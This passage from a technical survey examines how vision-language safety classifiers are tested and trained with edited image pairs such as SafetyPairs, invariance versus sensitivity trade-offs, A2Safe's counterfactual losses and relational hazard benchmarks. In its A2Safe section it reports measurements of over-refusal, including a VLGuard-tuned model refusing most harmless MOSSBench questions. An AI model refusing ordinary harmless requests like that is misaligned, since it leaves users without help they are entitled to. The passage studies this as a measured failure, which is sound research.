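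However, the list has only five questions to cover both kinds of fact, and anything they omit can change unnoticed. Both worked examples in the prompt ask only about the replaced object, which may lead GPT-4o to write few static questions. The questions are deliberately concrete, because asking whether the edited image is safe would rely on the same ability that the pairs are meant to test.

The automatic check rejected 72% of edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest, so about 22 of every 100 edits survived. Some of these were duplicates for the same photograph, and the final dataset has 1,510 pairs.

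The researchers' own check was whether the image matched the edit instruction, but a matching image can still be unsafe. Another worked example in the prompt replaces a masked attacker's knife with a baseball bat while the victim is still cornered. An image that followed this instruction would pass the check, although the policy forbids showing people engaged in violence. Both images in any real pair like this would be unsafe, but one would be labeled safe.

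### Why every edit runs from unsafe to safe

Helbling and colleagues got more realistic images by making unsafe scenes safe than by doing the reverse. They reason that there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe, but that most unsafe images have only one thing wrong with them. Working in this direction also avoids creating new harmful images.

The kitchen example partly supports this. Each of the 4 unsafe kitchens becomes safe after any one of three changes, but only 12 of the 28 safe kitchens can become unsafe through a single change. The argument fails for a scene with two separate hazards, such as a pan within a child's reach and a towel touching another burner, because removing only one leaves the scene unsafe.

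Editing images only from unsafe to safe can create a new spurious feature. Every safe image in the dataset was made by editing an unsafe original, so a classifier trained only on these pairs could reach perfect accuracy by detecting traces of editing, without learning anything about hazards. The pairs also can't include a hazard unless someone already has a picture of it.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a forerunner of SafetyPairs, used a control that helps with the first problem. LANCE tests ordinary image classifiers with edits meant to preserve the label. A language model changes one aspect of an image's caption, such as the breed of the dogs pulling a sled, and an image generator edits the picture to match. For the control, Prabhu and colleagues passed each photograph through the generator without changing its content. The accuracy of four classifiers moved by at most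 0.4 percentage points, compared with drops of 4.2 to 8.0 points after real edits, so traces of the generator can't explain the drops. The equivalent for safety pairs would be to run the unsafe originals through the editor too, perhaps with an instruction to change something harmless, so that both images carry its traces.

For LANCE, fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. In one of the failures, an image labeled "space bar", the edit had turned a typewriter into a stapler. If 5% of the labels are wrong, they could account for a good part of a drop of 4 to 8 points, because a classifier that correctly changes its answer is counted as mistaken. Prabhu and colleagues, however, consider such errors too rare to have much effect.

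### Guard models on SafetyPairs

Helbling and colleagues tested eight VLMs as guard models, with no extra training. Each model received one image and the policy, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They ran the same test on a balanced sample of LlavaGuard.

| Model | Accuracy, LlavaGuard | Accuracy, SafetyPairs | Unsafe images caught, LlavaGuard | Unsafe images caught, SafetyPairs |
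|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 72.9% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.9% | 63.2% | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 67.9% | 64.3% | 46.8% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3 14B | 62.5% | 57.9% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.3% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% | 47.0% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 67.3% | 67.1% | 51.2% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 63.1% | 46.2% | 39.2% |

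Every model did worse on SafetyPairs, with an average drop of 3.3 points across these eight models. Helbling and colleagues report a drop of about 5 points, but only GPT-4o's reaches 5. LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024 and the others from 2025. All are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The models lost accuracy mostly on the unsafe images, which are unedited LlavaGuard photographs, so the edited images are not the main reason for the drop. On average, the models caught 52% of the unsafe images in LlavaGuard and 44% of those in SafetyPairs. Their precision and recall imply that they raised false alarms on about 14% of the safe images in LlavaGuard and 12% in SafetyPairs, though GPT-4o's rate rose from about 10% to 13%. The most likely explanation is selection, since a hazard that one small edit can remove is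 probably small and therefore easy to miss.

The pairs are more informative when scored together. A model that gives both images the same verdict gets exactly one right, so

*accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of pairs with both right − share with both wrong).*

The difference in parentheses is 26 percentage points for GPT-4o, 46 for the best model, Gemma 3 4B, and 16 for the worst, InternVL3 14B. The most common error by far was calling both images safe, followed by calling both unsafe. Getting both images wrong was the rarest error, so GPT-4o probably told the safe image from the unsafe one in not much more than a quarter of the pairs.

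A badly placed threshold could produce errors like these, since a model might rate the unsafe image as slightly riskier but still call both safe. Helbling and colleagues checked four of the open models across all thresholds and found that SafetyPairs was still harder than LlavaGuard.

Some of the difficulty may arise in the VLM's image encoder, before the language model processes the image. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. In LLaVA 1.5's encoder, SafetyPairs images were more similar to their partners than LlavaGuard images were to their closest matches with the opposite label. LLaVA 1.5 also made more mistakes on the more similar pairs. This correlation doesn't show that the similarity caused the mistakes, because a small hazard could make the two encodings similar and also make the pair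 hard to judge for other reasons.

The pairs also helped train small classifiers. Helbling and colleagues took 2 to 32 examples per class, added edited safe copies of the unsafe ones, and trained a linear classifier on the outputs of a fixed image encoder. They tested four encoders, including DINOv2, which was not trained on text. The added copies improved results on held-out LlavaGuard images. These images were unedited, so the classifiers can't have gained by recognizing traces of the editor. However, some of the improvement may come from having more training images.

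### The same pairs under five policies

*Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists SafetyPairs alongside SafeEditBench, a second set of edited images that Piao and colleagues built to test their five policies. They edited unsafe LlavaGuard images with Google's Nano Banana to make safe versions, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labeled the images in all 62 pairs under each policy.

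The share of unsafe images ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Since only half the images are originals, at least 18% of the edited "safe" versions must be unsafe under the strictest policy. Under the most permissive policy, both images in every pair are safe, so a classifier should ignore all the edits. Relabeling is therefore an easy way to get both label-flipping and label-preserving pairs from one set of images.

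Piao and colleagues also trained a guard model on edited pairs. It scored 49.4 on SafeEditBench, compared with 45.6 for the same model trained on the original LlavaGuard data. The score is based mainly on F1, which combines precision and recall. The model scored 48.7 before either kind of training, so the edited pairs improved it by only 0.7 points, while the original data made it worse. The largest gain was under the most permissive policy, where "safe" is always correct. Because the same editor produced the training and test images, the model may have learned to associate the editor's traces with safety.

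### How much else an edit changes

*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSU-Bench, a dataset of 60 image pairs built to trace safety verdicts inside VLMs. Each pair comes with one question, such as "Can I swim here now?", and a mask marking the region the edit was supposed to change. Two annotators had to agree that the question and both images were harmless on their own, and that the question combined with each image had the intended label.

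In 46 of the 60 image pairs, the image editor also changed pixels outside the mask. The dataset's 57 text pairs instead keep the image fixed and change one word or number in the question, such as "behind the railing" to "beyond the railing". If a hazard depends on both an image and an instruction, editing the instruction isolates the change much better than editing the image.

Li and Liu's *EviSafe* (2026) is a benchmark with 903 generated images, in which some edits should reverse the verdict and others should leave it unchanged. Li and Liu warn that edits to a whole scene are less reliable than edits to an object, visible text or a small area.

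He and colleagues avoid generated pixels by using whole photographs and crops of them. In one of their examples, one crop shows damage to a lifting sling and the other doesn't. Cropping changes what the viewer can see but not the condition of the sling. Someone who wants to lift a load with it should get a warning in either case, because the damage may be outside the frame.

### Shadows, posture and plausibility

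Suppose an editor erases the child from the kitchen but leaves the child's shadow on the floor and reflection in the oven door. The two images differ in few pixels, but the label "safe" is doubtful, because a careful viewer would infer that a child is standing just outside the picture. If the editor removes the shadow and reflection too, the images differ in more places, but every difference is an effect of the child's absence, so the pair is closer to a true intervention on the child's presence. A pair that differs only inside a small mask may therefore be a worse counterfactual than one that differs more widely.

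Image editors have often left such effects behind. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) scored edited images by the percentage of correct answers to yes/no questions about shadows, reflections and other physical consequences. FLUX.1 Kontext, the editor used for SafetyPairs, scored 48.9%, compared with 59.9% for Nano Banana and 67.1% for the newer GPT-Image-1.5. FLUX.1 Kontext scored only 38.1% on questions about causal effects, such as how people or animals react when something near them disappears. Its overall score rose to 63.3% when the instructions described the expected physical results, but it also changed more of the image outside the intended region.

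Image editors are getting better at lighting. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) tested six recent editors on scenes where they had to turn on a light, and the leading ones showed how the light spread through the scene very well. *Domain-Grounded Candidate Selection for Agentic Image Editing* (2026) found that a commercial editor often removed shadows cleanly but could also invent objects or mistake a shadow for part of a surface. Prompts that explained shadows as blocked light made it more reliable.

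A hazard is harder to isolate when it depends on posture as well as an object. If an editor erases the knife from an attacker's raised hand, the attacker is still lunging at someone, and the scene may still be unsafe. Making it safe means redrawing the attacker and probably the frightened victim too, which replaces most of the scene. Even when replacing an object removes the hazard, the result can look odd, like a child holding a pencil as if it were a cigarette, and a classifier might react to the oddness.

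Even a physically perfect edit can't show which of the differences a classifier used. If the verdict changes when the child, the shadow and an adult's alarmed expression all disappear, the classifier may have been relying on the expression. To test this, an editor could keep the child and make the adult look calm, which should leave the verdict at "unsafe". Erasing a harmless object of about the child's size, such as a chair, would test whether any large edit changes the verdict. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar control for text.

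Computer-rendered scenes offer more control. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) rendered 500 scenes in 11 versions each, one physically correct and ten with a deliberate error such as a missing shadow or an unsupported object. They used the images to train and test models that detect bad edits, but the same technique could produce hazard pairs. A renderer could add or remove a virtual child and recalculate every shadow and reflection, so neither image would have editing traces that the other lacks, and no real child would have to be near a stove. Results from rendered images might not carry over to photographs, though. The renderer also calculates only light, so whoever builds the virtual kitchen must specify how an adult at the stove would react to the child.

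## Requiring a response to the hazard as well as indifference to the rest

A classifier that gives every kitchen the same verdict passes all invariance tests, so a specification needs more than a list of changes to ignore. It must also require sensitivity, which means that the verdict moves in the right direction after a safety-relevant change. A pair of pictures that differ only in the hazard can expose a lack of sensitivity, which no invariance test can do.

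Training for invariance can produce a classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs but ignores one kind of change that matters. This problem is more likely than a classifier that always gives the same verdict, which few people would install.

### Excessive invariance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier fail. Usually the alteration is harmless and the classifier wrongly changes its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the opposite failure. They compare a classifier D with an oracle o, such as a careful person, whose label is correct by definition. An altered input x′ is an invariance-based adversarial example if

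*D(x′) = D(x), although o(x′) ≠ o(x).*

To find such inputs, they built an image classifier that can run in reverse. It turns a photograph into a long list of numbers from which the photograph can be reconstructed exactly, but it uses only the first 1,000 numbers to assign probabilities to 1,000 kinds of object. They combined the first 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backward. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first. A different search method found the same weakness in ResNet-152, a standard network that doesn't run in reverse.

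Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem partly to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It rewards a classifier for predicting the label, and once one feature does this perfectly, the loss does little to encourage learning others. In one test, they added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, and its position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors in training, but when they removed the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of the digits.

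A kitchen classifier that relies only on the sticker has the same defect. Suppose it judges a dangerous kitchen with no sticker to be safe. This wrong verdict can count as either of two errors, depending on which kitchen we compare it with. If we add a sticker, the verdict changes but the danger doesn't, so the classifier is too sensitive. If we turn off the burner instead, the danger changes but the verdict doesn't, so the classifier is too invariant.

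To fix this, Jacobsen and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the label from the numbers the first one doesn't use, and train the network to make that prediction fail. Any evidence about the label then has to move into the numbers the first classifier uses. This reduced the reversible network's error rate on the pixel test from 57.1% to 34.7%. But the method applies to everything that predicts the label, so in the kitchen it would encourage the classifier to use the sticker as well as the burner.

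### Stability within a fixed distance

Many defenses against adversarial examples require a classifier to give the same answer for all images within a fixed distance of the original. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging change within that distance and trains the classifier to keep the original label despite it. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that this training makes classifiers more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

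In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain the problem with requiring a classifier to give the same answer for every change up to a fixed size ε. Let d be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label. If ε is greater than d, the classifier has to ignore a change that matters. If ε is smaller than d, harmless changes larger than ε can still alter its answer. No choice of ε avoids both problems when some harmless changes are larger than d.

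A lit burner can be a very small part of a photograph. In an example with made-up numbers, a grayscale photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a child who can reach a projecting pan handle. The Euclidean distance between two versions of the photograph is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness.

| Change | Pixels affected | Change in each | Euclidean distance | Correct verdict |
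|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone lights the burner | 400 | 0.5 | 10 | Changes |
| Someone dims the room slightly | 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 20 | Stays the same |
| Someone repaints the wall | 250,000 | 0.6 | 300 | Stays the same |

A classifier that must be stable up to a distance of 20 has to ignore the burner. If the limit is below 10, it can respond to the burner but has no protection against dimming. Measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel would separate the burner from the dimming, but not from the paint.

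A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one that always works is as hard as the classification task. A classifier with such a measure could always be right by copying the label of the nearest labeled example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task with classifiers that were stable under large pixel changes. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct original label for 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. The researchers altered digits within this limit, trying to make people read them as different digits. On 100 digits altered by a program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that a researcher altered by hand, it matched people's labels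 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered changes that should have changed the classifier's label.

Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem, probably because MNIST has no nearly identical digits with different labels. A test on a photo archive could miss the problem too if the archive never showed the same kitchen once with the burner on and once with it off.

Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off to appear in other image tasks once classifiers became stable enough. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found signs of it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They attacked a highly robust classifier with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the standard limit, and it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4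 then labeled those images. By the study's criteria, 727 no longer fit their original labels, and some clearly appeared to show a different animal or vehicle. The human sample was tiny, but the result suggests that even a limit most researchers considered safe allows some changes a classifier shouldn't ignore.

### Testing with the same kind of edit

Pixel distance is a crude way to define irrelevant changes, but even training only on edits that really are irrelevant isn't enough to avoid the trade-off. Dong and Qin (2026) show this in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, using a mathematical task in which they could prove whether an edit changes the answer.

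The task is to find the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total weight. Attaching a second network by one link never changes which of the original links belong in the answer, but attaching it by two links can, because this creates a loop that may make one of the original links unnecessary. Dong and Qin used several methods to train a model to keep its answers for the original links after one-link attachments. They then tested it on both kinds of attachment and on a third edit, which changes the answer by lowering the weight of an existing link.

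| | Before invariance training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly changed an answer after a one-link attachment | 2.91% | 0.52–2.02% |
| Responded to a two-link attachment that changed the answer | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Responded to a cheaper existing link | 99.5% | 99.5–99.6% |

Accuracy on unedited networks hardly changed. Anyone who tested sensitivity only with the third edit would have concluded that the extra invariance did no harm. The model had become less sensitive to attachments in general, including those that mattered. It lost sensitivity even without an invariance penalty, when Dong and Qin only added harmless attachments with correct labels to the training data.

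A kitchen classifier trained on label-preserving copies in which an editor adds stickers, toys and chairs might likewise learn to disregard added objects. A test that lights the burner wouldn't reveal this, but one that adds a child would.

The task doesn't force this trade-off. Dong and Qin took the model from before invariance training and ran it separately on parts of the network that a one-link attachment can't affect. It made no wrongful changes and still responded to 98.1% of the two-link attachments. But dividing the network correctly requires knowing the structure of the problem, which for a kitchen means knowing the equation for the hazard.

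### Training on both kinds of change

Without that knowledge, the obvious remedy is to train on decisive changes too. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on harmlessly altered digits from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered accuracy on digits whose correct label had changed from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both kinds at once gave 79.0% and 71.0%, which is a better balance but below the best result for each kind.

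In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar pattern in language models that judge whether one sentence implies another. Their synonym attacks replaced words with synonyms to make the answer change when it shouldn't, and their antonym attacks replaced one word with its opposite to find cases where the answer wrongly stayed the same. Training RoBERTa to keep its answer when words were replaced with synonyms reduced the success rate of synonym attacks from 31% to 10%, but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 67%.

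They then added a loss that pulls the model's representation of a sentence toward that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. The loss is zero once the antonym version is farther away than the synonym version by a set margin. Antonym attacks now succeeded 33% of the time and synonym attacks 28%. The model lost most of its protection against synonym attacks, but it resisted both kinds of attack better than an ordinary model, with nearly the same accuracy.

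### The losses in A2Safe

A2Safe (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety. It is a VLM that answers questions about images. It assigns probabilities to three safety states (benign, context-sensitive and unsafe) and three responses (answer directly, answer with limits and refuse). It also fills in an "evidence board", a record of what is in the image, what the user wants and how the two are related.

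For each suitable training example x, Xu and colleagues make two edited copies. The first, x⁺, changes something irrelevant, and the second, x⁻, changes the danger. Suppose x shows a child within reach of a handle sticking out over a lit burner, and the user asks, "Can I leave the room for a minute?" In x⁺ the wall is a different color, and in x⁻ the burner is off. Crome trains on the same two kinds of pair, but A2Safe compares the model's internal evidence as well as its outputs.

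The invariance loss compares x with x⁺:

*L_pre = D(p_E(x), p_E(x⁺)) + D(p_P(x), p_P(x⁺)) + λ_x |h(x) − h(x⁺)|*

Here p_E gives the probabilities of the three states and p_P those of the three responses. D is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they are identical. The last term, with weight λ_x, compares numerical summaries of the relations on the evidence board. Repainting the wall should therefore leave the verdict, the response and the recorded relation between the question and the stove unchanged.

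The loss for safety-flipping edits uses a risk score, s, which counts the probability of "unsafe" in full and that of "context-sensitive" by half:

*L_flip = max(0, m − ρ(s(x) − s(x⁻))) + λ_z × state loss + λ_f × response loss*

The value of ρ is 1 if x is the more dangerous version and −1 if x⁻ is. The first term is zero only if the risk score moves in the right direction by at least the margin m, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.25. The other two terms are cross-entropy losses for the correct state and response in the edited copy, each with a weight of 1.

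With made-up probabilities, the margin term works as follows:

| | Benign | Context-sensitive | Unsafe | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner lit | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Burner off, early in training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Burner off, later in training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Early in training, the risk score falls by only 0.15 when the burner is turned off, so the margin loss is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. Later, if the score for the lit burner is still 0.65, turning the burner off lowers it by 0.40 and the loss is zero. If the score had risen by 0.10 instead, the loss would be 0.35. A model that gave every scene the same score would have no invariance loss but a margin loss of 0.25 on every flipping pair.

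The margin alone doesn't ensure a correct verdict, because a score can fall from 0.95 to 0.65 while "unsafe" remains the most likely state. The cross-entropy terms correct this. If "benign" is right for the cold stove, the state loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20 early in training, twelve times the margin loss, and it is still 0.51 later in training.

The third loss concerns locality:

*L_loc = |h_rest(x) − h_rest(x⁻)|*

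This loss compares summaries of all the evidence outside the edited part of the image or question. It would increase if turning off the burner also changed the model's record of the child or the handle. This discourages the model from reinterpreting the whole scene in response to a flipping edit. But the loss can also penalize correct changes, such as the disappearance of an erased child's shadow outside the region marked as edited.

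The full counterfactual objective is a weighted sum of the three losses, plus losses for filling in the evidence board correctly on both copies.

### Results with and without each loss

Xu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. They measured safety on SIUO, where the image and the question are each harmless but unsafe together. They measured needless refusals on MOSSBench, which asks harmless questions about images that look sensitive. General accuracy is the average score on five visual question answering tests.

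| Training | SIUO safety score | MOSSBench refusals | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 89.88 | 27.00% | 76.27 |
| VLGuard | 90.41 | 98.33% | 59.72 |
| SafeGRPO | 93.85 | 24.33% | 78.10 |
| A2Safe | 95.72 | 14.67% | 78.34 |

The model fine-tuned on VLGuard, an earlier safety dataset, came close to calling everything unsafe. It averaged 96.86 on three tests of more explicit attacks, so those scores alone would have made it look very good. A2Safe did better on both kinds of error and slightly improved general accuracy.

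The counterfactual losses explain only part of this improvement. Without them, the rest of the system, including the evidence board and a critic that reviews difficult cases, raised the SIUO score to 92.91 and lowered refusals to 17.33%. The next table shows what each loss added. "Stable" is the percentage of safety-preserving edits after which the model stayed consistent, and "responsive" is the percentage of safety-flipping edits after which it changed both state and response correctly.

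| Counterfactual losses | Stable | Responsive | SIUO safety score | MOSSBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 70.8 | 92.91 | 17.33% |
| Invariance only | 94.2 | 75.6 | 93.64 | 15.33% |
| Flipping only | 85.6 | 90.4 | 94.88 | 20.67% |
| All except locality | 90.2 | 83.4 | 94.31 | 17.00% |
| All three | 93.8 | 89.6 | 95.72 | 14.67% |

When trained only for invariance, the model failed to respond to about a quarter of the flipping edits. Training only on flipping edits corrected most of these failures but made the model refuse more harmless questions than it did with no counterfactual losses. With all three losses, the model scored within a point of the best result on each kind of edit.

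The locality loss seems to matter more than its modest role suggests. If the flipping-only version also left it out, as the label implies, then adding the invariance loss lowered responsiveness from 90.4 to 83.4, and adding the locality loss brought it back to 89.6. The locality loss would then avoid most of the familiar trade-off between invariance and responsiveness.

The invariance loss by itself, however, slightly improved responsiveness, unlike in Dong and Qin's experiment. This is encouraging, but the preserving edits changed wording, backgrounds and appearance, whereas the flipping edits changed things like actions, intentions and text in the image. Dong and Qin's results suggest also testing changes of background or appearance that do affect safety. For example, an electric burner that glows red differs from a cold one mainly in color.

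It is also unclear how much the margin contributes. The experiments add or remove the whole flipping loss, including its cross-entropy terms. Those terms amount to ordinary training on correctly labeled edited examples, and they might be enough without the margin.

The benefits may extend beyond the system's own edited pairs. On EviSafe, Li and Liu's benchmark, the full system changed its response correctly after 83.7% of targeted edits, compared with 67.8% without the counterfactual losses.

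### Who sorts the edits

The objective assumes that the edited copies have been sorted correctly into the two kinds. If someone put "burner turned off" among the safety-preserving edits, the invariance loss would train the model to ignore whether a burner is on, and the model's stability score would improve as it learned this.

Xu and colleagues sort the edits using a written policy, a fixed teacher model that proposes labels for ambiguous cases, and human checks of those labels. They then filter out pairs whose meaning, location or label seems wrong. Without the filter, responsiveness fell from 89.6 to 83.2 and refusals rose to 18.00%, slightly more than with no counterfactual losses. Rauter and colleagues saw a much worse failure when they further trained an ordinary digit classifier on 500 altered digits. Accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% when the labels came from the program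 that altered the digits, but only to 95.0% when they came from ten people.

Careful labeling doesn't determine which edits to use. A2Safe uses one flipping copy per example, so it could have the problem that Joshi and He found with narrow sets of edits. If the editor nearly always removes the child, the model can meet the margin without learning about the burner. The objective also can't determine how to classify an edit when policies differ. Moving a child from two feet to four feet from the stove could be a flipping edit under one policy and a preserving edit under another.

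Sorting edits by type doesn't work either, because whether turning off the burner is a flipping edit depends on the handle and the child. Edits whose effect depends on a combination of details are also harder for A2Safe. It responded correctly to 91.3% of flipping edits that changed the user's intention, but to 86.5% of those that changed only how an image and a question relate, when each was harmless alone.

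## Hazards that depend on a combination of objects, instruction and rule

In the kitchen example, the burner, the handle and the child are dangerous only in combination. A designer who divides features into causal and spurious ones therefore cannot correctly put the child in either group, because the child's presence matters beside a boiling pan but not beside a cold stove.

A more flexible scheme would give each object points and raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. This works for the pan, with one point per condition and a threshold of three. It can fail when a home has two separate hazards. Suppose a child with a boiling pan and a candle with a curtain are both dangerous, but a child with a curtain and a pan with a candle are both safe. No set of points classifies all four pairs correctly. Each dangerous pair must reach the threshold, so the four objects' points must add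 up to at least twice the threshold, but the safe pairs contain the same four objects and must each fall below the threshold, so the same points must also add up to less than twice the threshold.

### The interaction term

He and colleagues measure how much one factor's effect depends on another by crossing two images with two requests, which gives four cases. Write f_ij for the label of image i with request j, where 1 means risky and 0 means not. The interaction term is

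*Δ = (f00 − f01) − (f10 − f11).*

The first bracket is the effect of changing the request with one image, and the second is the effect of the same change with the other image. If the two effects are equal, Δ is zero. The formula works for any two factors, including those in the kitchen. In the table, 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes" for each factor.

| Factor i | Factor j | Held fixed | f00 | f01 | f10 | f11 | Δ |
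|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child within reach | Burner lit | Handle projecting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Child within reach | Burner lit | Handle turned in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sticker on wall | Burner lit | Handle projecting, child within reach | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car on the left | Country drives on the left | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The sticker row has no interaction because lighting the burner is equally dangerous with or without a sticker. The burner still matters, so Δ = 0 doesn't mean both factors are irrelevant.

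The child and the burner interact only if the handle sticks out. Someone who tested only kitchens with the handle turned in would conclude that the child and the burner never matter. The difference between the first two values of Δ, 1 − 0 = 1, is a three-way interaction, and detecting it requires testing eight kitchens instead of four.

In the driving example, changing the side of the road has opposite effects in the two countries, which gives the largest possible interaction. The sign of Δ depends only on which setting of each factor we call 0.

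We can also apply the formula to a classifier's scores. If a score is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, the contributions cancel and Δ is always zero. Applying a threshold to such a score can give the right verdicts for the pan, but not for the driving example.

### Relations between objects

Many objects in a laboratory are dangerous only in the wrong place. Chakraborty and colleagues ran into this problem while building LabHazVision, a set of 1,207 generated laboratory images. They tried using two VLMs to check whether each image matched its intended description. GPT-5.2-Pro agreed with human reviewers on only 21.3% of the images, compared with 63.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. In one case, GPT-5.2-Pro mistakenly called a laboratory hazardous because it contained a biohazard waste container, which is not a hazard unless the waste is stored improperly.

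To make the images, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-5 turn written scenarios into scene graphs, which list the objects in a scene, their states and the relations between them. One graph records that a bottle of ether is on an open shelf, that the shelf is near a window and that sunlight reaches the ether. An image generator then drew each scene from its graph. Across 20 hazardous scenarios, 85% of the images drawn from graphs matched the scenario, compared with 35% of those drawn from plain captions. The caption-based images often had the right objects in the wrong relations, or left out a sign of danger such as escaping vapor.

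They then asked seven VLMs whether each scene was hazardous. The table shows F1 scores for five of them when given the image alone, the image with a prompt to write a scene graph first, or the original graph without the image.

| Model | Image alone | Image, writing a graph first | Original graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
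| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The models evidently knew enough about laboratory safety to judge most scenes once they had the relevant facts in writing. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in extracting relations from pixels. That is probably part of the difficulty, but GPT-5 was also told to include only the key objects in the original graphs, so a model reading a graph didn't have to find the one relevant detail in a cluttered room.

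One version of the original graphs tagged objects with their inherent risks, such as "flammable" or "breakable", and the other, used in the table, did not. Removing the tags raised precision (the share of alarms that were correct) for all seven models. It rose from 0.68 to 0.88 for Mistral Medium 3 and from 0.79 to 0.92 for Qwen3-VL 8B. A "flammable" tag stays the same wherever the bottle stands, like the fixed points in the scheme above, and such tags seem to have led models to report hazards in safe arrangements. The weakest model, LLaVA-NeXT, still did better overall with the tags because it missed many more hazards without them.

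Chakraborty and colleagues also trained small models to write a scene graph before giving a verdict, rewarding each answer for correct formatting and for a correct verdict. On 256 test images, this training raised the F1 score of Qwen3.5-2B from 0.35 to 0.78. Adding a loss that directs the model's attention to the relevant part of the image raised it to 0.81. On a small set of real photographs, the untrained model detected 1 of 13 hazards, while the fully trained one detected 7 and raised no false alarms on 8 safe scenes.

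Practice at the task, rather than the graphs, could account for much of these gains. The reward didn't depend on whether a graph was accurate, and the reported comparisons don't include a model trained on the same verdicts without writing graphs.

### Relations that make an action premature

A robot's own actions change the relations between objects, so two actions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in the wrong order. For example, a robot that has to move a small table with a vase on it should take the vase off first. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 507 household tasks in a simulator. In 248 of them, the danger comes from one object supporting another, containing it or being close to it. The other 259 are controls whose safety conditions don't depend on such relations.

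Each safety condition applies to a particular risky action. If the robot takes that action at step k, the condition must hold in the state just before it, s_(k−1). A robot that moves the table, drops the vase and then puts the vase back has therefore failed, even if every object ends up in the right place.

Seven VLMs controlled the robot. In the controls, they completed 83–94% of the tasks, and the best model completed 91% safely. When the danger depended on a relation, they completed 52–73% of the tasks, but only 16–40% safely. The next table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed safely.

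| Relation | GPT-5.4, relational danger | GPT-5.4, controls | Claude Sonnet 4.6, relational danger | Claude Sonnet 4.6, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 49% | 93% | 44% | 94% |
| Containment | 34% | 3% | 35% | 30% |
| Proximity | 37% | 99% | 38% | 100% |

For support and proximity, the relation seems to make a large difference. But for containment, both models did worse on the controls, which had difficult hazards of their own. The relational tasks may also be harder in general. Claude completed every proximity control but only 53% of the tasks with a proximity hazard, so some of its low safety score comes from tasks it did not finish.

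Telling the models about the risks helped only some of them. In the support tasks, more detailed safety prompts made some models act more safely, but sometimes reduced the number of tasks they completed.

### The same scene with different instructions

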